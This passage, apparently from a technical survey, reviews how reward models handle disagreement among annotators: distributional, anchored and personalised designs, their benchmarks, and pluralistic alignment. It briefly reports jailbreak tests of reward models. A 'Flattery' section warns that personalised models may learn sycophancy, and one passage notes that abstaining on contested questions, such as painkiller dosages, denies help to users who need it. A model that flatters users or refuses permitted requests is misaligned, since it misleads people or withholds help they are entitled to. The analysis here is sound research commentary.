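Siththaranjan and colleagues started with artificial items, each with a position a between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an item below 0.8 at a. Above 0.8, half the people valued it at 2a and half at zero, so the average was still a. The distributional models correctly gave items above 0.8 a wide spread of values.

The researchers then used Anthropic's early feedback data, in which half of the comparisons record the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no label showing which instruction applied. They measured the effect of this hidden context with

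r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of s²),

which is the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, but 0.53 meant two instructions for one model and a single instruction for the other, so r² has no fixed threshold for disagreement.

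They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one. The distributional models scored each answer by either the average or the first percentile of its score distribution. Using the first percentile penalises contested answers heavily.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer (%) | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts (%) |
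|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance, both, average | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, both, first percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical, both, average | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, both, first percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Recording the spread did not help by itself, and the improvement came entirely from the penalty. When judged by their average scores, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. These results concern language-model feedback, but the disagreement came from two sets of instructions. Differences between people who follow the same instruction may be much harder to detect.

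### What comparisons leave open

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, object that comparisons alone can't determine both the averages and the spreads. Adding a constant to every average leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as with ordinary rewards. In this model, multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged. If 69 per cent of annotators prefer x to y, x's average could be 0.5 higher than y's with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 5 higher with a combined standard deviation of 10.

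How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the spread. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores could be shifted by their own constant and scaled by their own multiplier without changing the predicted comparisons. The comparisons therefore can't show whether people are more divided over one prompt than another. Shifting and scaling don't affect the ranking of answers within a prompt, even by the first percentile. But the first-percentile ranking depends on which answer has the wider spread, which can't be determined from a single pair. In the 69 per cent example, if all the spread belongs to one answer, the other ranks higher by the first percentile. By a count of the unknowns, settling the question for one prompt takes at least four answers, compared in every pairing. With only two answers per prompt, the model has to rely on patterns across prompts.

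The problem gets worse if scores for different answers aren't assumed to be independent. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) let scores rise and fall together, as they would if people who like one long answer tend to like others. They prove that, with three or more answers, pairwise comparisons can't recover the averages and correlations even after the constant and multiplier are fixed. For example, if all the averages are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

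Asking annotators for the best of three answers solves this part of the problem. Suppose two long answers and a short one have equal averages and equal spreads. If each annotator likes or dislikes the two long answers together, and feelings about the short one are unrelated, the short answer wins half the time. If tastes for all three are unrelated, it wins a third of the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices determine the averages and correlations in their model, though the overall scale is still set by convention.

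*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a paper from July 2026, raises a wider objection.

 The log-odds of choosing x over y, in the model that *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses, are

attention × (r(x) − r(y)) + default,

where the default is a leaning that doesn't come from the reward, such as a habit of picking the first answer shown. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. A nearly even vote could therefore reflect divided preferences or inattentive annotators, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which.

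### Quality labels as anchors

Fang and colleagues try to fix the scale by adding two coarse labels, or anchors, to each answer. One records whether the answer's score exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂, which amounts to sorting answers into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

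μ − τ₁ = s × z₁ and μ − τ₂ = s × z₂.

The two equations have one solution, s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁. With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that 84 per cent of people call at least normal and 50 per cent call good has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69 and 50 per cent, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The upper threshold alone would not distinguish these two answers. The method assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good".

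The training loss is the preference loss plus λ times an anchor loss, which is −log of the probability the model gives the correct class of the three. The researchers set λ to 0.1 and the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Preference datasets often lack such labels, so the researchers generated them with Skywork, a public reward model, and two DeepSeek language models used as judges.

They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama picked the correct answer after training on MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

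| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, majority labels | 69.0 | 59.9 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, vote shares | 72.6 | 60.4 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3 | 60.9 | 88.2 | 60.4 |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9 | 61.3 | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 60.5 | 88.8 | 61.8 |
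| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 61.3 |

Anchors clearly helped on RewardBench after training on MultiPref but made little difference elsewhere. Some of the benefit may come from learning from a better judge, since Skywork alone scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only 81.7 per cent and both models trained with its labels scored higher. An ordinary reward model trained with the same quality labels would have separated the two effects, but the baselines do not include one.

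Both benchmarks have one correct choice per pair, so a high score doesn't show that the predicted spread matches people's disagreement. Fang and colleagues checked the spread directly only in a simulation whose scores followed the normal distributions that the model assumes. There, the anchored model recovered both the averages and the spreads.

The source of the anchors is a more serious problem. The proof requires the share of people who would put an answer above each threshold, but Skywork and the DeepSeek judges each give only one verdict per answer. Those verdicts can improve the average scores, but they don't measure how much people differ. Labels from several annotators per answer would fit the proof better. HelpSteer2 could be a starting point because its annotators scored each answer separately.

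### Penalising, asking and abstaining

The usual way to penalise contested answers is to replace the average score with a low percentile, μ(x) + Φ⁻¹(q) × s(x). At the first percentile, this subtracts 2.33 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement to assess the picks. Lower percentiles led to better picks on average. This supports caution about uncertain scores but doesn't show what happens to minorities.

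A penalty can protect or harm a minority. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the college-admissions chatbot, suppose 20 per cent of students have low incomes and gain 5 units from reading about the Pell Grant, while the rest lose 0.5. The table describes these students in two ways that differ only by a constant added to the low-income students' scores, which can't be inferred from comparisons.

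| | Low-income | Others | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version: mention the grant | 5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | −1.6 |
| First version: omit it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second version: mention the grant | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Second version: omit it | −5 | 0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

The average favours mentioning the grant by 0.6 in both versions. The penalty reverses that preference in the first version and strengthens it in the second. Whether the penalty helps low-income students depends on whether mentioning the grant counts as a bonus or omitting it counts as a harm. We can't tell which from comparisons, but we could from the students' quality labels if the students used the labels in the same way.

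A chatbot could instead ask for clarification when the spread is wide. This could help a minority considerably, because the user's reply would count for more than the pool's vote. But it would add a turn for everyone, including users with ordinary preferences. The chatbot would also need a threshold that means the same thing across prompts, which comparisons alone don't provide. Small groups would trigger the question less often. If two camps differ by d and the smaller has a share p, the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5d for an even split but only 0.22d for a minority of 5 per cent.

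Abstaining has the same threshold problem, and it favors minorities who object to an answer over those who need one. If a chatbot declines to give painkiller dosages because annotators disagree, the annotator who wanted no figures gets roughly what she wanted, while those who wanted figures get nothing. Neither Siththaranjan and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested asking or abstaining, so the case for both rests on argument.

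For cases that require a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A minority would still lose the decision, but its view would remain available to later users. To do this, the developer would need the dissenters' reasons, which a variance doesn't contain.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

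A developer can also keep disagreement in the training data without predicting a spread. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of handling this disagreement in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, including one for toxicity. The study covered 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, with about three ratings each.

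The researchers made five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used DPO to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from before fine-tuning.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
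| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. However, keeping all ratings also produced a larger training set, with 5,475 ratings, while the average, majority and random methods each produced one per pair. Participants disagreed on about 85 per cent of pairs, so requiring unanimity would have left only around 260 pairs.

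Dataset size can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both produce one label per pair. A likelier reason is that three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. The researchers broke these ties at random, which makes majority voting resemble choosing a rating at random, and those two methods had similar results. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it merges them into one number. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings but weak evidence for recording who disagreed or how widely.

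The toxicity measure limits the conclusion further. Two experts checked the automated scoring on only 50 responses, with 85 per cent agreement on average across toxicity and emotional awareness. The score also applies one standard of toxicity to everyone, although men in the study tended to rate answers as less toxic than women did. A lower score therefore doesn't show that any particular participant would find the model less toxic, and an evasive answer could score well without being useful. All seven models also had their safety training removed or weakened, which left unusually large room for improvement.

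### Who holds which view

Even a perfectly measured spread doesn't show who holds which view. Suppose users split evenly between wanting long and short answers, and evenly between wanting formal and casual ones. If everyone who wants long answers also wants formal ones, and everyone else wants short and casual ones, two versions of a chatbot can satisfy everybody. If the two preferences are unrelated, it takes four. The split on each question is the same in both cases.

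Correlations between answers would distinguish the cases, but they would not show what the current user prefers. If 30 per cent of annotators prefer y, the model can give each new user a 30 per cent chance of preferring it, but the spread does not show which users do. To do better, the model needs information about the user, such as a few of her choices, and training data that show which choices came from the same person.

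## Reward models fitted to individual annotators

If the data identify who made each comparison, a developer can train a reward model that scores the same answer differently for different annotators. Hardly any annotators make enough comparisons to train a whole reward model on their own, so the main designs train most of the model on everyone's choices and fit only a few numbers or sentences to each person. The shared part limits which differences between annotators the model can represent.

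### Personal weights on shared dimensions

The simplest design gives everyone the same dimensions and each person their own weights. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the reward of answer x for person i as

rᵢ(x) = θᵢ₁ψ₁(x) + θᵢ₂ψ₂(x) + …,

where ψ is a shared network that reduces a language model's representation of the answer to a short list of numbers, and θᵢ is a list of personal weights. The weights can be negative. This design therefore allows reversal as well as reweighting, unlike the annotator masks for face similarity. But if ψ gives two answers the same numbers, every person's reward for them is the same too. The design has no room for someone who draws a distinction that the shared dimensions leave out. Like a metric learned from preferences, the fitted weights also mix concepts with values.

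*LoRe* (2025) uses a small set of shared reward functions, which serve as a basis for everyone's rewards:

rᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁R₁(x) + wᵢ₂R₂(x) + ….

Its name is short for low-rank reward modelling. The rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer. The table has low rank if a few columns, mixed in different proportions, can reproduce all the others. The algebra is the same as in Park and colleagues' design, so people can again differ only in their weights on a shared set of basis rewards. If those weights can't be negative, the model needs a basis reward that penalises detail to represent someone who dislikes it.

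### Ideal points mixed from prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model and build each person's ideal point from K shared prototypes p₁, …, p_K:

aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K, with weights of at least zero that add up to 1.

The model predicts that person i will prefer the answer with the smaller value of ‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖², where x is the prompt and answer, aᵢ is the person's ideal point, and f is a shared network that maps both to a new space. Because f is the same for everyone, people share a metric and differ only in their ideal points. On the usual reading, this version of PAL allows different values but not different concepts. It would fit a misleading ideal point to an annotator like Bea, who wants the same answer as Ana but sees differences in caution as larger.

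The mixing rule also limits which preferences the model can represent. If the prototypes' ideal lengths range from 50 to 300 words and f leaves length unchanged, no mixture of them can have an ideal length of 400. A person whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype's gets the nearest position a mixture can reach.

In a second version, what a person wants depends on the prompt c. Each prototype is a function g that turns a prompt into a preferred direction, and the personal direction is

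zᵢ(c) = wᵢ₁g₁(c) + … + wᵢ_K g_K(c).

The model compares this direction with each mapped answer, f(x), and favours the answer whose direction is closer. It can therefore represent someone who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. The personal direction works like a set of weights on shared dimensions, so this version lets annotators weight those dimensions differently or reverse them, as far as mixtures of the prototypes allow.

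To add a new user, the developer keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only that user's K weights. Before the user has made any choices, the model can use the average of existing users' weights.

### A vector inferred from past choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes each person with a list of numbers z. One network reads some of her past comparisons and estimates z, and a second network scores answers with z as an extra input:

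P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x, z) − r(y, z)).

The design is a variational autoencoder, a type of network that estimates a range of plausible values for z instead of one. Such networks usually maximise

average log-probability of the choices − β × (distance of the estimated z from a standard distribution).

The distance is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When a person has made only a few choices, the penalty keeps her estimate close to the standard distribution, and more choices can move it further away.

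VPL is more flexible than a weighted sum because z can enter the scoring network at any point. Changing z could change which answers count as similar as well as which are preferred, so the model can in principle represent people who differ in both concepts and values. But it learns z only from preferences, and the objective does not separate concepts from values within z.

### Profiles in words

A written profile can make that distinction explicit. It can state that a user regards dosage figures as dangerous advice, or that she regards them as harmless but wants a chatbot to withhold them. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, produce such profiles from a person's comparisons in three steps:

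1. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred and gives a reason. The method keeps the reasons behind correct guesses, tries ten random selections of comparisons, and retains the set that best predicts other choices by the same user.
2. The language model writes a profile, or persona, from the retained reasons and choices.
3. With the persona as context, the method searches for past comparisons that work best as examples.

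The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a language model that acts as a judge, or into the input of a reward model.

The first step, inferring the reasons for a person's choices, is the weak point. A wrong reason still has about an even chance of predicting which of two answers the person chose, and there are few held-out choices to expose the error. Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against statements PRISM users had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini judged a persona a strong match for its own user's statement in 56 per cent of cases, and for a random user's statement in about 46 or 47 per cent. The personas therefore contain some information about their users, but a single sentence in one is weak evidence of why someone made a choice.

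### Learning from examples in context

A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, can also adapt to a person from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Group preference optimisation (GPO), a method from 2023, trains a transformer to predict a group's preferences from earlier ones. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simplified version for one person. Let δₗ be the difference between two answers' features in her l-th comparison, and let zₗ be +1 if she chose the second answer and −1 if she chose the first. For a new pair with difference δ, the predicted probability that she chooses the second answer is

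σ((z₁ δ₁ᵀUδ + … + z_N δ_NᵀUδ) / N).

Each past choice contributes to the prediction for the new pair, and U, a table of weights shared by everyone, determines which past choices are relevant. The model assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, so it allows the same differences between people as Park and colleagues' design.

Sun and colleagues prove that this model can give wrong probabilities for some new people even after unlimited examples. As a person's preference for one option gets stronger, the share of times they pick it levels off towards 100 per cent. The average of their choices therefore isn't proportional to their reward weights, and no single U can correct that for every possible person.

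The paper describes adaptation from two-way choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but its theorem covers only a restricted one-layer transformer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's weights from her choices, given enough varied comparisons, so the choices contain the information even though this architecture can't fully extract it.

One proposed way to improve reward models for individual annotators is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, where evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, the difference in reward equals half the average choice divided by the average response time. In simulations, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69 to 88 per cent for people unlike those in training, but lowered it from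 93 to 91 per cent for people like them. On choices between foods by 42 people, accuracy for new people rose from 63 to 71 per cent with 16 examples, but only from 58 to 61 per cent with four. None of these tests used chatbot answers, where the time to decide would also depend on the answers' length and the person's reading speed.

### What sharing a representation saves

Suppose a language model represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. A linear reward for one person then has 4,096 unknown weights. If everyone's rewards depend on the same eight combinations of those numbers, the combinations contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 unknowns, shared by everyone. With 1,000 people, that is about 33 unknowns per person, plus eight personal weights. Park and colleagues use this shared structure to reduce the number of unknowns, and they prove bounds on how much data the method needs.

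Their guarantee assumes that the annotators' weights vary enough to cover every shared dimension. If all the annotators weighted detail and caution in the same ratio, the model could learn only that one combination from their choices. It could not then be fitted to a later user who weights the two differently, however many comparisons she made. Varied annotators therefore help even users who resemble none of them, because the model can learn from their choices which dimensions people can differ on.

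Park and colleagues also propose sorting people into clusters and fitting one reward model per cluster when individuals provide too little data. Choosing between the two methods involves a trade-off between bias and variance. A personal estimate is noisy because it uses few comparisons, and clustering reduces that noise but makes the estimate slightly wrong for most members.

A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose each comparison gives a noisy reading of how much a person values detail, with a noise variance of 4, and that true values within a cluster have a variance of 0.25. From n comparisons of her own, the expected squared error is 4/n. The average of a cluster of m people has an expected squared error of

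0.25 × (1 − 1/m) + 4/(nm).

With five comparisons per person and 20 people in the cluster, the personal estimate has an error of 0.80 and the cluster estimate has an error of 0.28. With 50 comparisons per person, the errors are 0.08 and 0.24. The two errors are equal at 4/0.25 = 16 comparisons per person, whatever the size of the cluster.

That figure is an average over people. For someone whose true value is 1 (two standard deviations) from the cluster's average, her own estimate is more accurate after only about four comparisons. A developer who clusters everyone with fewer than 16 comparisons would reduce the average error but increase hers. Clusters also work best when people form distinct groups, but the ratings of artworks showed a continuous spread.

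### Results on real choices

Many tests of these methods use simulated disagreement. To test PAL, Chen and colleagues built a varied dataset from Anthropic's collection of written personas. They also tested it on real judgements of summaries and images, where it matched strong pooled reward models. But they concluded that the rigid instructions behind such datasets remove much of the variety a personal model could learn. Success with simulated annotators shows that a method can find differences that fit its assumptions, but it is weak evidence about how well those assumptions fit people.

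Ryan and colleagues tested several designs on choices by real users. Their data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, who came from many countries and discussed values and controversial subjects. Each person had at least five comparisons, with a median of 7 in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. The researchers kept only questions that seemed open to personalisation and pairs on which five automated judges tended to disagree, so the test is harder than usual. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

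| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without personal information | 54.2 | 53.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Judge with demographic details | – | – | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 54.8 | 61.6 | 52.1 | 55.2 |
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
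| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with personas | 69.0 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The pooled Bradley-Terry model outperformed GPO, VPL and PAL in every case. The test favoured the pooled model, which trained on tens of thousands of unfiltered comparisons, while the three personal methods trained on the smaller, filtered set. The result shows that a developer with plenty of pooled data is better off using it than switching to a personal model trained on much less.

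The last two rows are a fairer test of how much personal information helps, since both models had the larger dataset. Adding personas made no clear difference. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 72.2 per cent on Chatbot Arena and from 63.5 to 64.0 per cent on PRISM, well within the margin of error. Only about 60 per cent of the training examples from PRISM and 18 per cent from Chatbot Arena came with a persona, because the other users had provided too little data. Personas might therefore help more if users had longer records.

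SynthesizeMe did help a judge that had no training on these datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra comparison from a user, from 2 up to 15, and five were enough to beat the same judge without personal information. These results don't show how many comparisons a personal method needs to beat a trained pooled model. They may also overestimate the gain from each comparison, because the researchers measured accuracy at each number of comparisons on people who had made at least that many, and frequent users could be easier to predict for other reasons.

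### Personalized RewardBench

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the two answers to a question should differ mainly in how well they suit one person. It contains 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle or society, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's needs, giving the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

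The needs come from real users, but those users never chose between the answers, so the benchmark lies between real and synthetic disagreement. The best reward model scored 75.9 per cent in one subject area without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal needs and general good sense. Differences in answer quality may also contribute. Raters gave the preferred answers on society 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, and simple classifiers using only style identified the preferred answer in up to 65 per cent of cases. The top-scoring model, Gemini-3-Flash, had also generated both answers.

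When Gemini-3-Flash received the list of needs, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 per cent. Inferring those needs from a user's past questions is the difficult part. Adding the raw history to a general reward model's input made the model less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely needs recovered most of the lost accuracy, and often made the reward model more accurate than it was without the history.

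The researchers also trained the personal designs on Chatbot Arena data and tested them with and without a summary of the user. The table gives average percentage accuracy across the three subject areas.

| Method | 3B, no summary | 3B, summary | 8B, no summary | 8B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
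| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

The Bradley-Terry model did best on the smaller Llama, and VPL did best on the larger one when both had the summary. The ranking depends so much on the underlying model that it is weak evidence of which design is better. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to change VPL and PAL to work from a description instead of past choices. The scores therefore don't measure how well either method learns from a person's comparisons.

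Predicting preferences accurately also doesn't guarantee better answers. The researchers used six general reward models to select a small chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot, then had a language model judge the results against each user's needs. Accuracy on the benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the quality of the selected answers and 0.37 with the quality of answers after training. One reward model with an accuracy of 49 to 59 per cent came second of the six in both tests.

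### New users and demographic substitutes

One objection to all these designs is that a new user has not yet made any choices to fit a model to. PAL starts from the average user and updates a few weights. This is reasonable for a typical user, but an unusual user gets the pooled model's mistakes until she has made enough choices to correct them. Showing her pairs on which the prototypes disagree could shorten that period, because her choices on those pairs reveal more about her weights than choices on pairs where the prototypes all agree.

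Demographic details are available sooner than past choices, and on PRISM they helped the smallest judge more than SynthesizeMe did. Its accuracy was 55.0 per cent with demographics and 52.1 per cent with SynthesizeMe. The order reversed with larger models. At 70 billion parameters, a judge given examples of the user's past choices reached 57.8 per cent, while one given her demographic details reached 53.9, slightly below the 54.4 per cent of a judge given no information about her. Ryan and colleagues conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. GPO, VPL and PAL also mostly beat the demographic judge, but it is fairer to compare the judges with each other because, unlike those three methods, they were not trained on preference data. The judges' results agree with the evidence from faces and artworks, where ten to twenty judgements usually described a person better than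 her background did.

### Privacy

Collecting a record for each person creates a privacy problem, and deleting the original comparisons may not solve it. Andrews and colleagues could often tell which of two annotators was American and which was Indian from their fitted masks alone. A vector or set of weights fitted to a chatbot user might reveal similar information. A written persona is easier for the user to check, but anyone who obtains it can also read it.

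People might protect themselves by sharing less data. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that predict how individuals will rate a text. Across 46 datasets, annotators who had rated fewer texts were not significantly harder to predict. The researchers suggest that withholding data is therefore unlikely to harm a user much, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

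This seems to conflict with the gain of 0.8 points per comparison for SynthesizeMe. But the two studies used different tasks and methods, and Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people, who may differ in more than the number of items they rated. A direct test would remove some of one person's ratings, refit the model and measure how much worse it predicts her ratings. Until someone does that for chatbot feedback, the evidence for withholding data is weak.

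### Flattery

A model trained on one annotator's preferences may learn to tell her what she wants to hear. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could worsen this tendency, known as sycophancy, which already occurs in models trained on pooled preferences. The problem is hard to detect because comparisons don't record whether an annotator liked an answer's content or its presentation. If the well-organised answers she chose also agreed with her politics, a reward model could learn to reward the agreement. Flattery would then count as an improvement when the model was evaluated against her own judgements.

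Ryan and colleagues suggest two safeguards: letting users see and change what the system has inferred about them, and separately checking every answer against fixed ethical guidelines. Seeing and changing these inferences would help a user who dislikes flattery, but not one who enjoys it. The guidelines could stop a chatbot from endorsing a dangerous belief, but often wouldn't prevent it from mildly agreeing with a mistaken one.

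A developer using personal weights could also fix the weight on accuracy and let only the others vary. This requires a dimension that measures accuracy, and a method that learns its dimensions from preferences is not guaranteed to produce one. A separately trained accuracy score would be safer.

### Who the models predict well

Personal models are most justified for people whom a pooled model serves badly. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that existing methods predict these people's ratings least accurately. They tested 15 algorithms on ratings of hate speech, politeness, sentiment and similar qualities. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people gave the same text a different rating, then compared this disagreement score with the algorithms' errors on ratings held back from training.

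Within a dataset, an increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in error (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 5, 0.025 corresponds to an extra 0.4 in mean squared error. The association held when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms, including the simple averages.

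The finding fits a limitation of several designs. Models that learn shared dimensions or prototypes from a pool of annotators learn most about the pool's common differences, and rare combinations of tastes have little influence. But the study covers ratings of short texts, and none of the 15 algorithms was a reward model for chatbot answers.

Annotators with higher prediction error can still gain more from a personal model. Suppose a pooled model has an error of 0.10 for typical annotators and 0.30 for unusual ones, and a personal model reduces these to 0.08 and 0.20. The unusual annotators still have higher error, but their error falls by five times as much. Lowmanstone and colleagues report how error rises with disagreement, but not how much each annotator gained over a simple average, though their data would allow that comparison.

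Some of the relation may come from careless annotators, because the disagreement score doesn't distinguish them from people with stable but unpopular opinions. Only errors on people with stable opinions count against personal models. The researchers suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines, like training annotators to agree, could make the data look more uniform than the people who will use the model.

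### When the largest group is not the closest

Even a large group can hold unusual opinions. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small and medium-sized language models with people who had rated the offensiveness of online comments. The researchers divided the annotators by age, gender and region, and looked at the ten largest groups. The largest, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, had the smallest share of members close to the model in 14 of 16 comparisons.

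The researchers call a model's prediction a ghost prediction when no human annotator chose that label. For each one, they measured how poorly the label fitted the model's usual pattern of confidence. They summarised these measurements in three numbers, which form the "ghost annotator". They then described every human annotator with three similar numbers and found the quarter of annotators closest to the ghost. If groups didn't differ, about 25 per cent of each would fall in that quarter.

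When the ghost came from any of three other datasets, the figure was 21 to 22 per cent for the young men from Sub-Saharan Africa and 28 to 29 per cent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues see the consistency of this result across models and datasets as a sign of bias in the pretraining text. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 12 comparisons used the same annotators and produced almost identical figures, and chance alone gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a group of 169. When the ghost came from the same dataset as the annotators, the group's share ranged from 13 per cent for the smallest Llama to 27 per cent for a larger one.

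The study also can't support Lai and colleagues' conclusion that adding more annotators from a group fails to help that group, because they used existing models and didn't train any on these annotators' ratings. Their result does show that a model's labels for the same texts won't necessarily resemble a group's ratings just because the group is large in the dataset. The data include about 32 ratings per comment and record which annotator gave each one, so researchers could fit both pooled and personal models and measure how much the 169 men gain from each.

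## What one model should answer when its users disagree

Even with an accurate reward model for every user, developers would still have to decide what a chatbot should say when people disagree about a public question. The chatbot could agree with each user or describe the disagreement. Sometimes everyone has to get the same answer, as when a model moderates an online forum. Pluralistic alignment means training or designing a model to represent differing human views instead of one average view. Researchers pursue several versions of it, which can conflict with each other.

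### Three aims

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralistic model:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a stated perspective.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

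*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, applies Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism to whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want one with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change. An Overton reply describes all three positions. A steerable model reasons from the user's chosen priority, such as the needs of people with limited mobility. A distributional model recommends a broad expansion in 50 per cent of its conversations, an expansion with exemptions in 30 per cent, and no change in 20 per cent.

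No single reply can do all of this. A reply that describes every position fails a user who asked for one perspective, and a recommendation picked at random in proportion to how many people hold each position leaves out two of the three positions. A system can still switch between aims, for example by describing all the positions unless the user names one.

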